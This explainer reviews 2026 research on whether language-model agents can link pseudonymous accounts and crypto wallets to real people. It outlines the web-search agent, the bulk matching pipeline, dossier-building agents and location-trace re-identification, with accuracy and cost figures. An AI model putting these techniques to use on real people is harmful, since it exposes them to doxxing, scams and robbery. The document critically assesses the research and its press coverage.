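# Can AI agents link crypto wallets to people through social media? The February 2026 deanonymization preprint and the evidence on wallets

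## What the preprint claimed and why crypto holders took alarm

Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Payers and payees appear only as strings of characters, called addresses, so strangers can see how much an address holds but usually not who owns it. Deanonymization means linking an address, or a pseudonymous account on a website, to a real person. Researchers also use the word for linking two accounts that belong to the same person. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic have sold blockchain tracing for years, and academics have studied the deanonymization of online accounts since at least 2008.

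In February 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues released *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, a paper showing that large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) can link pseudonymous website accounts to people. Around 26 February the crypto news site Protos covered it in *AI agents want to identify your crypto wallet using social media*, and some crypto holders took the paper as a warning that AI could now unmask their wallets. That was the readers' inference, because the researchers tested data from Hacker News (a forum for programmers), Reddit, LinkedIn and interview transcripts, but no wallets. Linking wallets to people this way may still be possible, and other research has studied parts of the fuller process, but the February results are not evidence for it.

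### Addresses, wallets and pseudonyms

An address is a publicly visible string of characters used to send and receive funds on a blockchain. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys needed to spend the coins at one or more addresses. *The Masks We (Think We) Wear* (Wang, Dimova and colleagues, 2026) uses the words in roughly this way, describing wallets as the main interface through which people manage their addresses. Journalists often write "wallet" when they mean an address. The difference matters because one wallet can hold many addresses, and an observer who finds one has not automatically found the rest.

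Pseudonymity means acting under a lasting name or address that is not openly tied to a legal identity. Using the same pseudonym for a long time is a weakness because each new post or payment adds to what observers know about one unnamed person, and a single successful match puts a name to all of it. Matching a forum account to a person reveals who wrote its old posts, while matching a crypto address reveals who was behind every payment in and out, none of which the owner can delete.

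Crypto holders had faced this problem before. After the crypto lender Celsius went bankrupt, public records listed customers' names with the dates and exact amounts of their transactions, but not their wallet addresses. Reddit users quickly noticed that the dates and amounts could be enough to find people on the blockchain, and warned that criminals could learn who still had coins. Crypto holders therefore already had reason to pay attention to news of a cheap, automatic way to link pseudonyms to names.

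### What Lermen, Paleka and colleagues reported

ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, directed the research and ran the main experiments. *AI tools can unmask anonymous accounts* (Hart, 2026), a report for The Verge, also lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars program.

The team built two attacks. One used an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. The agent received a profile or transcript without a name and searched for the person online. From 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, it correctly identified nine of the scientists, according to CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*. The other attack compared two large collections of profiles to find pairs that belonged to the same person, such as a LinkedIn page and a Hacker News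 account from which the researchers had removed names and links. Earlier attacks needed structured data such as tables of film ratings, but this one worked on ordinary posts and comments.

Precision and recall measure how well such an attack works, and a headline that gives only one of them tells readers little. Suppose 100 people each have a pseudonymous account in the candidate pool, the set of profiles the attacker searches for a match. The attacker proposes an account for 60 of them, gets 54 right, and abstains on the other 40, proposing no match because it is unsure. Precision is the share of guesses that are correct, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. Recall is the share of matchable people whom the attacker matches correctly, here 54 out of 100, or 54%. Abstaining more often raises precision but lowers recall. If the attacker guessed only in the 20 clearest cases and got them all right, precision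 would be 100% and recall 20%.

The February paper's headline result was a recall of up to 68% at 90% precision, compared with almost zero for the best method without language models. Out of 100 people who could be matched, that means 68 correct matches, seven or eight wrong ones, and no guess for the remaining two dozen. The 68% was the highest result, and recall at the same precision was only 8.5% when the researchers tried to match Reddit users by the films they discussed in different communities.

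### How the news spread

Protos wrote that crypto influencers were treating the paper as a terrifying warning, but named only one, Mert Mumtaz, chief executive of Helius Labs, which supplies infrastructure for the Solana blockchain. The article says Mumtaz amplified the research among crypto users but does not quote Mumtaz, so it is hard to tell whether Mumtaz was talking about wallets in particular or online privacy in general. By 27 February the crypto exchange MEXC had reposted the article, which exposed more crypto holders to the idea that the research applied to wallets but added no evidence for it.

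Coverage outside the crypto press was mostly about online accounts. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the paper with readers on 2 March in *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026), which relies on the researchers' own summary. That summary is about posts and does not mention cryptocurrency. Later that month Paleka told CyberScoop that for anyone whose safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them, "this security model is now broken." Many crypto holders are in that position, though Paleka was not speaking of them.

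Hart did bring up crypto, but the article's subheading describes Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as probably safe. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute made the same point to Hart, noting that Nakamoto's identity is still a mystery even though techniques for unmasking people have improved for years. This offers ordinary holders little reassurance, because Nakamoto is a single, exceptionally careful case, and most people who chat about their coins on Reddit are far less careful.

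Two papers returned to the subject late in the year with stronger models. In November, Iyyer (2026) reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the newest models can often name a writer from one text, without web access. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. On 1 December, part of the February team published a follow-up, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), in which agents answered intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. The agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. Both results suggest that the February findings on accounts and people, if anything, understate what newer models can do.

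Two days after the follow-up, a rumour that AI had broken the cryptography underlying Bitcoin alarmed the crypto market. Bitcoin fell by almost 14% at one point, and the crypto market as a whole lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) that also covered the profiling study. The outlet noted that there was no public evidence for the rumour. Broken cryptography is a separate threat from deanonymization, though the two are easily confused. It would let someone take coins without knowing who owned them, whereas linking an address to a person doesn't let anyone spend its coins.

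### The Protos article beside the paper

Protos describes the outline of the research correctly. It lists the four steps of the bulk attack (extract, search, reason, calibrate) in the right order and acknowledges that the researchers "didn't focus on crypto wallets specifically." This is an understatement, since none of the paper's datasets contains an address or transaction. Protos itself makes the connection to wallets when it adds that "the implications for crypto are obvious."

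Every match in the February experiments paired one text about a person with another. A LinkedIn page and a forum account can share an employer, a city, a university and a taste in programming languages, and language models are very good at noticing such overlaps. A wallet address normally shows only amounts, times and the other addresses it has dealt with. To link it to a person, an attacker needs that person to have written something distinctive that also shows up in the ledger. The February paper has no data on whether people do this often enough.

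Some details in the article are also off, or at least unsupported:

- Protos reports that the researchers used Claude tools. For the bulk attack, the researchers name models from Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT families. They do not disclose which model ran the agent that searched the web, so Claude may have had a part there, but Protos gives no source for it, and a few paragraphs later has ChatGPT doing the reasoning. The mix-up may come from Anthropic's other connections to the work, as the supplier of the interview transcripts and one of the institutions involved.
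- The article speaks of taking in posts by "billions of humans." The largest candidate pool in the experiments had about 89,000 accounts, and the researchers' figures for bigger pools are extrapolations.
- The cost of under $4 per attempt belongs to the web-searching agent. Protos places it after an account of the bulk attack, which is a separate system. In either case the money paid for an attempt to find a person. The paper has no price for finding an address.
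- Protos points out that many people use the same address again and again, which lets observers infer a great deal about them. This is true, and people who trace payments have known it for a long time. It is not a finding of the paper, and exploiting it takes no language model.

Protos also writes that users of consumer agents are already asking them to connect wallets to activity elsewhere. This is quite plausible, but the article gives no example, and users asking doesn't mean the agents answer correctly.

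### Publication status

The February paper is a preprint, meaning its authors put it online without waiting for other specialists to review it for a journal or conference. Computer scientists do this routinely, and preprints vary in quality.

A version of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* has since appeared on the 2026 website of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with a somewhat different abstract that leaves out the 68% figure. ICLR puts papers in its main program through full peer review, but its site also lists workshop items, such as Song's *Opening Remarks* (2026) at a workshop on the safety and security of agents. The paper's listing doesn't establish that it was peer reviewed, because it names no track or workshop and mentions no review.

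The deanonymization paper is probably an ICLR workshop paper, though this is an inference from the timing and an online bibliography. Submissions to the main conference closed in September 2025, and the ICLR abstract describes an attack on interview transcripts that Anthropic released in December 2025. As of May 2026, the bibliography, csauthors.net's *Daniel Paleka*, listed one of Paleka's 2025 papers under the ICLR proceedings but the deanonymization paper only as a preprint. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main conference papers.

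The lack of peer review is probably a weaker reason to doubt the numbers than the missing code. The researchers withheld their matching code and processed datasets because releasing them would have made it trivial to attack real people. That choice is defensible, but it means outsiders cannot simply rerun the experiments to check the results.

### From a post to somebody's coins

Crypto holders fear that an attacker could start from a pseudonymous account and end up with a person's name and a list of their holdings. This would take several attacks in a row to establish three links.

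The February paper measured the link from account to person. That link starts with the posts of someone who writes under a pseudonym and leads to their legal name, or to another account where they are less careful.

An attacker who starts from a post has to find the author's address. If someone mentions in a forum that they bought a certain amount on a certain day, or complains about a transfer that took hours, the attacker looks for an address whose transaction record fits. This means matching times and amounts to addresses on a ledger, so accuracy figures for matching forum accounts do not apply.

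Once an attacker has found one address that fits a person, they try to link it to the person's other addresses. Investigators have long done this by looking for patterns in transactions. Wallet software can also help expose these links. Wang and colleagues observe that wallets routinely exchange data with blockchain infrastructure and websites in ways that may reveal a connection between a user's addresses, though users tend to assume their addresses stay separate unless they choose to reveal one.

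Not every attacker needs all three. Someone who posts about their trades under their real name has supplied the link from account to person, and someone who publishes an address next to their name, for instance to collect donations, has also supplied the link from post to address. A robber may not need an address at all. If someone boasts of a large holding under a pseudonym and an agent finds their real name, the robber has a target without looking at a blockchain.

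## An agent that searches the web for the person behind an account

Finding the person behind a pseudonym used to take a skilled investigator hours of reading and searching, so few people tried to identify ordinary users. The web-searching agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* does this work by itself. It has no fixed list of candidates, so the person could be anyone who has left a trace online.

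A language model first reads an account's posts and writes a profile of the person. The profile contains facts the person stated, such as a job, and facts the model inferred, such as a likely age. The researchers remove names, usernames and other details that would directly identify the person, then give the rest to the agent as a description of someone to find. The agent searches the web, compares sources, judges how well each candidate fits the description, and either gives a name or abstains.

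Suppose an account's posts show that its owner teaches chemistry at a university in a rainy northern city, moved there from Portugal and keeps bees. None of these facts is enough on its own to identify the owner. But the agent can look through the staff pages of a few universities, pick out two or three chemists who studied in Portugal, and then find a local newspaper article about one of them keeping bees. A human investigator would use the same clues, and according to the researchers, the agent mainly makes the work cheaper.

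The researchers withheld the agent, its exact prompts and its tool setup, as well as their matching code, so only an outline of the method is public.

### Accounts with a known owner

To check the agent's guesses, the researchers needed to know who owned each account. They therefore chose accounts whose owners had revealed their names, and made the accounts look anonymous. They deleted any detail that would lead straight to the owner if typed into a search engine, such as a personal website or a username on another service, and replaced the names of projects the owner had founded with vague descriptions. They kept employers, universities, cities, hobbies and even local cafés, because searching for a café, for example, doesn't reveal who its customers are.

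The February paper reports four experiments with the agent. The researchers knew the right answers in three of them. In the fourth, which used interviews with scientists, they had to judge the matches by hand.

| Whose profiles | Tried | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Share of all named correctly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
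| Reddit academics | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit career posters | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists (judged by hand) | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

The Hacker News experiment is by far the largest. All 338 users had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public Hacker News profile, so the researchers could check the agent's answers against a name. The outcomes they list add up to 337, and they don't explain the missing account, but it could change precision by less than half a percentage point. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, and the researchers give a 95% confidence interval for precision of 86% to 93%.

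The academics posted on Reddit forums about university life under usernames that contained their real names. The career posters had shared their LinkedIn pages on a software engineering forum to get advice on their résumés. Both groups are small, so the percentages are rough. The agent named only ten of the career posters, and one more mistake among those ten would have cut its precision from 90% to 80%.

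The agent abstained on most of the Reddit career posters, many of whom wrote about software engineering in general terms, without mentioning employers, projects or qualifications that would set them apart. People who only discuss coin prices or trading strategies probably resemble the career posters more than the academics, though none of these experiments included them. People in all three groups had chosen to link their accounts to their names, which probably makes them easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

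The researchers point out two further weaknesses in this kind of test. Each experiment gives only one pair of precision and recall figures, so it doesn't show how many people the agent would find if it had to be more cautious. The researchers also could not tell how much of the success came from the language model and how much from the search engine, because commercial search engines are opaque.

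### Interviews without an answer key

The 125 interviews with scientists are part of a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details blacked out. An AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. It also asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, and their answers gave clues to who they were.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, showed that a description of a specialised project can identify a scientist almost as well as a name. A language model first picked out the 24 scientists who had mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that matched each description, rated its confidence in each candidate, and gave reasons for and against. Li repeated the search until no new candidates got the top rating. Seven interviews had a top-rated match, and Li accepted six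 after comparing the full transcripts with the publications. In the seventh case, the scientist's paper was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors.

Li's six matches are publications, and only some of them identify a single person. A thesis has one author, so finding it identifies the scientist, but a paper with five authors leaves five possibilities unless something else in the interview narrows them down. The February paper slightly overstates Li's result by describing it as six identities recovered.

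The February team ran its own agent on 33 scientists from the same collection who had talked about their past research. The agent named 11 people. In the other 22 cases, it abstained or the model refused the task. The researchers rejected two of the names because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic careers. That left nine successes, or 27% of the scientists the agent tried to identify. The 7% rate implied by "nine out of 125" includes 92 scientists it did not try.

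By the February team's own judgement, its agent found nine matches, 50% more than Li's six, but the team also tried more interviews. The success rates were almost the same, at 27% for the February team and 25% for Li. With so few cases and two different definitions of success, the results don't show that either method is better.

Neither result has firm ground truth because the interviewees' names are not public. A researcher can check the agent's answer for a Hacker News user against the user's LinkedIn link, but for an interview can only read the transcript, read about the person the agent named, and judge whether the two fit. This catches contradictions, as it did twice in the February experiment, but it is much worse at catching an error when the agent names a colleague from the interviewee's laboratory who fits just as well. The researcher also relies on much the same evidence as the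 agent, so a coincidence that misled the agent could easily mislead the researcher.

Li told Anthropic about the findings the day after the interviews came out and suggested taking the interviews down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

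Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in October. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. Because they also didn't know the interviewees' true names, they built a test from 822 people whose names they did know. These people had answered questions on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people discuss their jobs and lives, and had revealed who they were and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write a made-up interview with each person in the style of Anthropic's. Thirty people who tried to tell real interviews from made-up ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

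The five best of the fifteen model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the speakers, even though Wen and Li had blocked r/IAmA from the search results. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use.

The test also helps separate the language model's contribution from the search engine's. Three open-weight models could name 15% to 28% of the speakers without web access. With web access, even the best set-up retrieved a page naming the right person for only 53% of the interviews. When the right name appeared in the results, the agents chose it 91% of the time on average. Finding the right page seems to be the hard part, which suggests that people with little about them online under their real names are fairly difficult to identify this way, even if they post a lot under a pseudonym.

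Wen and Li also found that the models' confidence ratings helped separate right names from wrong ones. The models could propose several names for one interview. For the six strongest set-ups with web access, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, but 89% to 97% of the names rated high-confidence were right. An attacker could therefore discard the weak guesses automatically and keep a fairly reliable list, though some other models' ratings were much less trustworthy.

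The gap between 3.4% and 48% is at least partly due to who was in each test. Every person in the made-up interviews had a public web page, which the interviews drew on. Most of the real interviews were with ordinary workers, many of whom may have no published work for an agent to find. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as an estimate for the whole population.

### From a phone's movements to a name

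Agents can also start from records that contain no writing. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, June 2026) tested agents on location traces, the timestamped coordinates that phones send out and data brokers sell. A location trace is more like a blockchain record than a forum post is, because it consists of times and numbers.

The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to let the study use their home and work addresses. They simulated three weeks of phone location data for each person around the real home and workplace, adding invented leisure stops and the kinds of errors that real phone data contains. The agents could use only public sources and could not use fake profiles or other deception.

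The agents first worked out where the phone was at night and during working hours. They found the street addresses of those places and checked a Swiss government register to see what kind of building the home was. They could continue if it was a single-family house, but the search could end there if it was a large apartment block. The agents then looked up residents in public directories, compared them with people who worked at the work address, and sought independent confirmation before giving a name.

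The agents named 19 of the 43 participants and got 18 right, which is a precision of 94.7% and 42% of all participants. The researchers had also searched the web themselves and concluded that 25 participants could be identified from public information. The agents found 72% of those and missed the other seven mostly through caution. In two cases they narrowed the search to the right household but not to one person, and in two more they found the right name but judged the evidence too weak.

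For comparison, Thees and colleagues cite a 2007 study that correctly named about 5% of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and a telephone directory lookup. Language models are probably only part of the reason for the improvement. In the older study, it was hard to convert coordinates into the right street addresses, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses that drivers reported. The Swiss traces were also simulated around a correct home address, which may have made them tidier than real ones.

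Blockchain records resemble phone location records only to a limited extent. The place where a phone spends every night points to a building, and public directories list who lives in many buildings. A crypto payment points to another address on the ledger, and no public directory lists the owners of most addresses. The Swiss study shows that agents can put a name to an anonymous record when public sources connect the two, but not that they can do so without that connection.

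### What a correct name costs

Running the February agent on one profile cost between $1 and $4. Some attempts fail, so the cost of each correct name is higher:

cost per correct name = cost per attempt × number of attempts ÷ number of correct names

The agent correctly named 226 Hacker News users in 338 attempts, which is about 1.5 attempts and $1.50 to $6 per correct name. At the same price range per attempt, a correct name costs about $2 to $8 for the Reddit academics, $4 to $16 for the career posters, and, if the nine matches are right, $4 to $15 for the interviewed scientists.

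Other teams' costs are similar. Thees and colleagues paid an average of $2.24 per person, and each search took 17 minutes. The total works out to about $5.35 for each of the 18 correct names. Li paid less than $0.50 per attempt, and each attempt took about four minutes. If Li had tried each of the 24 interviews once, each matched publication would have cost less than $2, but Li repeated the searches, so the real cost may be higher.

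These sums leave out the work of checking the names. The February agent gave 251 names for the Hacker News users, and an attacker without the answer key would not know which 25 were wrong. This hardly matters to someone sending scam emails, who would waste only one email on each wrong name. Someone planning a burglary would want to be surer, because a wrong name could lead them to the wrong person's house.

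Careful users would also cost more to find. If the agent correctly named only one in twenty of them, each correct name would cost $20 to $80, still roughly what a professional investigator charges for an hour. A success rate that low would protect most individuals, but it would not make the method too expensive to try on many people.

### Starting from a name

In all of these experiments, the agents had to identify people. In December, Paleka and colleagues instead gave their agent each person's identity and had it write a dossier on them using only sources that anyone can query online.

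Researching a named person is quite different from finding the person behind a pseudonym. An agent given a name already has the right person, unless it confuses them with a namesake. It can use each fact it confirms, such as an old employer or a sister's name, to search for the next, and its mistakes are usually individual false claims in a mostly correct dossier. With only a pseudonym, the agent has to pick one person out of everyone who might have written the posts, and a wrong pick makes the whole result worthless. A high score on researching named people therefore doesn't mean that an agent can unmask the same share of pseudonymous accounts.

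Some crypto holders' names appear in public or leaked records, as the names of Celsius's customers did. An attacker who already has a holder's name may want their home address.

In a small test with consenting volunteers, the agent matched the accuracy of professional investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, gives the details. Three investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, worked through 88 questions about seven volunteers. They could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. After about four hours, they had answered 55% correctly, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent reached the same score for $16.

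With a larger average budget of $70, the agent answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that no investigator had. The investigators might have closed some of the gap with more time, and the rules kept them from interviewing witnesses or visiting places, as they normally would. Seven volunteers is also a very small group. The comparison supports the claim that agents are much cheaper at online research, but provides little evidence about how they compare with investigators who can also work in person.

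According to Antipov, the agent produced about 140 dossiers, averaging 12,800 words and 12 photographs, for roughly $100 each. It searched social networks, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search leaked data. 89 volunteers read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire, rating its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% of them found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to find, and 27% thought that exposing the information could do serious harm.

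The volunteers' median estimate was 30 hours for a human to produce something comparable. At $72 an hour, that would cost $2,160, more than twenty times as much as the agent. These estimates are weaker evidence than the test against investigators, because most people have little idea how long such research takes.

The volunteers' accuracy ratings are more trustworthy because people know the facts of their own lives, which also gives the dossiers better ground truth than the interview experiments. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one error, but this is consistent with the high ratings because the dossiers were long. When the researchers checked 20 volunteers' dossiers in detail, they found that about 3% of the claims were false, and they could not settle another 2%. At that rate, a dossier with 300 claims would contain about nine false ones.

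Some of the errors were harmless, as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for the profile of a volunteer's sister. But 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements could have caused significant harm. One dossier contained a false accusation that a volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. An employer or a blackmailer reading such a dossier could not easily tell which parts were false.

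The correct findings could be just as damaging. The agent worked out that one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner had overlapped. It found another volunteer's home address, which the volunteer was sure had never appeared online. Paleka and colleagues write that the agent sometimes went beyond ordinary web searches, such as by inferring a person's time zone from records of their programming work.

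The team also tried to mislead the agent in a small test with one volunteer. According to 爱范儿, they planted false details online, including a different birth year and home town on social media and an acknowledgement of an invented girlfriend in a research paper. The agent compared sources and noted in the dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately leaving a false trail. Only the acknowledgement had any effect, adding 5% to the cost of the search. The false details clearly didn't work in this test, but one volunteer isn't enough to show that they never do.

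The agent connected some volunteers to anonymous accounts they had used for years. This finding is especially relevant to crypto holders because an attacker who knows someone's name could use such an account to learn whether that person owns coins and what they have written about them. Both press reports mention these discoveries, but neither gives the number of hidden accounts the agent found or missed.

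## Matching accounts in bulk: extract, search, reason, calibrate

The bulk attack in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* searches a fixed collection of profiles, not the whole web, for matches. In one experiment, the attacker has people's LinkedIn pages and wants to find their pseudonymous Hacker News accounts. This reverses the agent's task, which was to find the name behind an account.

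### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. It had removed the subscribers' names and left only films, ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this didn't make the subscribers anonymous. An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings could pick out the right record 99% of the time, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of subscribers, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days. (The February paper's 68% is an unrelated figure.)

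The attack gives more weight to rare things. Knowing that somebody watched a blockbuster rules out few people, while knowing that they watched an obscure French horror film rules out almost everyone. The February team adapted this idea to professional profiles so that they had an older method to compare with their own:

weight of an attribute = 1 ÷ log(1 + number of users who have it)

similarity of two profiles = total weight of the attributes they share ÷ total weight of the attributes that at least one of them has

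Suppose a LinkedIn page lists London and two programming languages, Python and Erlang. In the candidate pool, 30,000 users mention Python, 2,000 mention London and 50 mention Erlang. With natural logarithms, the weights are 0.097, 0.132 and 0.254, which add up to 0.483. A Hacker News account with Python and London scores (0.097 + 0.132) ÷ 0.483, or 0.47. An account with only Erlang scores 0.254 ÷ 0.483, or 0.53, so one rare attribute scores higher than two common ones. The logarithm keeps rare attributes from dominating the score entirely. Erlang is 600 times rarer than Python in this pool but counts only 2.6 times as much.

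To accept a match, Narayanan and Shmatikov also required the highest score to exceed the second highest by at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. When they compared a few dozen public profiles from the film website IMDb with the Netflix records, this gap was about 28 standard deviations for one user and about 15 for another. For nearly all the others, it was no more than two.

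This kind of matching needs structured data: a table with one row per person and a fixed set of columns. Film ratings already come in that form, but forum posts have to be converted. If someone complains about the Northern line, a human reader may guess that they live in London, but the formula can't use the complaint until somebody has ticked the London column. Somebody also has to choose the columns. The February preprint's version had 332 columns, covering programming languages, cities, companies, schools, job roles and seniority, so a distinctive hobby couldn't contribute to a match.

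A blockchain also has fixed columns for amounts and times. So once someone has extracted an amount or date from a post, the older style of matching may work better than the newer methods for comparing texts when linking the post to an address.

### Extract

As with the web-searching agent, a language model first turns each account's posts into a short profile. Here it also summarises the LinkedIn pages. The attacker then has two collections of short texts in similar terms, which are much easier to compare than a CV and ten years of posts about software.

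In an invented example, a LinkedIn page shows that its owner designs hearing aids in Aarhus, has a degree in linguistics and used to work for a bank in Dublin. A pseudonymous account complains about Danish childcare, explains how to save power in tiny audio devices and once mentions coming to programming from linguistics. Its posts never name an employer. The profile extracted from them might record that the author lives in Denmark, has a young child, works on low-power audio hardware and studied linguistics.

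Extraction can fail because the posts contain nothing distinctive, or because the model mistakes a joke or a story about a friend for a fact about the user. Temporary facts can also mislead, since someone who was looking for a job one year probably had one the next. For one of the Reddit experiments, the researchers used a cheaper model to discard generic comments and a stronger one to summarise the rest. The stronger model refused to summarise 83 users' posts because of inappropriate content, so the experiment excluded those users.

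Du, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this step in detail in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one infers facts about the author, and one checks new facts against the existing profile and removes duplicates and contradictions. Each inferred fact comes with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5.

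The team ran AutoProfiler on 250 active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. It found about 86 facts per user. Fewer than 5% of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier, so nearly all of the facts were about things like education, work, family and health. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 facts by hand and agreed with every one that had a confidence score of 4 or 5, which made up 98% of the 1,000. They could only check whether the facts followed from the posts, not whether the users had told the truth.

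A test on Twitter had better ground truth. The researchers masked names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets of well-known people, built profiles from the remaining text, and asked GPT-4 to name each person. When GPT-5 built the profiles, GPT-4 identified 75% of the people with the inferring agent working alone and 95% with all four agents. These rates don't apply to ordinary users, because GPT-4 was told that each person was a public figure and could draw on its training data about famous people. The higher rate with four agents is more informative, because it shows that one pass over someone's posts misses usable clues. A full profile cost about $0.59 with GPT-4 and took 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a human.

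AutoProfiler builds profiles but doesn't link them to people. Du and colleagues tried that step by hand for the ten Reddit users who looked easiest to identify. LinkedIn's search filters narrowed the candidates for each user to fewer than five people. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single LinkedIn page.

Extraction has improved since then. In the dossier study by Paleka and colleagues, the agent worked out one volunteer's home address from letters and digits in a family email domain that most people wouldn't recognise as an address.

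### Search

The second step finds the candidates whose profiles look most like the one the attacker started with. A computer converts every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the most similar lists. This is called nearest-neighbour search. The February team measured similarity by the angle between two lists, treating each as an arrow in space:

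cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The arrows for (4, 1) and (8, 2) point in the same direction, so they score 1, while those for (4, 1) and (1, 4) score 8 ÷ 17, or about 0.47.

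Embeddings make it possible to compare accounts without predefined columns of attributes. "Designs hearing aids" and "works on low-power audio hardware" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close together, so nobody has to decide beforehand to record audio hardware as an attribute.

Search also makes the attack affordable. Without it, a language model would have to compare each of 987 LinkedIn pages with 89,000 Hacker News accounts, which is roughly 88 million pairs. Keeping only the 100 nearest accounts for each page leaves fewer than 99,000 pairs.

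Search often ranks the right account near the top but not first. An embedding reflects overall resemblance, so an audio engineer in Copenhagen with a similar job and family could outrank our linguist in Aarhus. In an experiment with Reddit histories, search put the right candidate first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. The later steps could not recover the remaining 20%, because they received only those 15 candidates.

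### Reason

In the third step, language models compare the shortlisted profiles in detail and choose at most one. In the LinkedIn experiment, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, read the 100 candidates and either picked the most likely one or abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is stronger and more expensive, then checked the chosen pair, so it had to examine only one candidate per LinkedIn page.

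In our example, the cheaper model might choose the account with the linguistics degree because few hardware engineers have one. Much like the Netflix formula, it gives rare details more weight, but it judges rarity from general knowledge instead of counts. The stronger model can then look for contradictions. If the account's owner wrote about living in Toronto during years when the LinkedIn page lists a job in Dublin, the match is probably wrong.

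The typical error is a match to a stranger who resembles the right person. If the search misses the right account, the first model may still pick the closest wrong match, and the check may not catch the mistake if that person has the same job in the same city.

These comparisons depend mainly on what people write about. Writing style is a separate source of evidence, and measuring it is called stylometry. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built an agent that measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of words. It gives these measurements to a language model, which judges whether two texts have the same author.

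They tested the agent on news articles. In the easiest task, half of the articles were by one known journalist and the agent had to say which. Zhang and Zhang scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The agent scored 0.827 when it had 500 earlier articles by the journalist to learn from, and 0.674 when it had ten. Comparing embeddings scored 0.500 in both cases, no better than guessing, probably because embeddings capture a text's topic much better than its style. The February attack's search step is therefore likely to miss most stylistic clues.

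The agent did much worse without a suspect. Even with a database of journalists and their work, its first guess was right for only 7.8% of articles. When it had to find candidates through web search, its list of 20 included the right journalist 1.2% of the time, and the complete attack identified nobody. News articles are a hard test because editors and house style make journalists sound alike. But the test is easier than identifying forum users in one respect, because few of them have left 500 samples of their writing under their real names.

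Newer models can sometimes identify an author without being given samples of their writing. Besides the Reddit comments, Iyyer gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, but the model named the author of 55% of them. This works only for people whose other writing appeared often enough in the model's training data, so prolific authors are at much greater risk than people who have published little.

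### Calibrate

The reason step produces a list of proposed matches, some of them wrong. The calibrate step ranks them by likelihood so that the attacker can keep the most likely ones and discard the rest.

The simpler way to rank matches is to have the model give each one a confidence score when it checks the pair, as the LinkedIn and film experiments did. This works even for an attacker interested in a single person, but the model judges each pair separately, so a 0.9 for one pair may not mean quite the same as a 0.9 for another.

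For the Reddit histories, the researchers held a tournament instead. A small model looked at two proposed matches at a time and said which was more plausible. After each round, the software updated every match's rating and paired it with another of similar strength, as chess tournaments do. The ratings follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into a ranking:

chance that match A beats match B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

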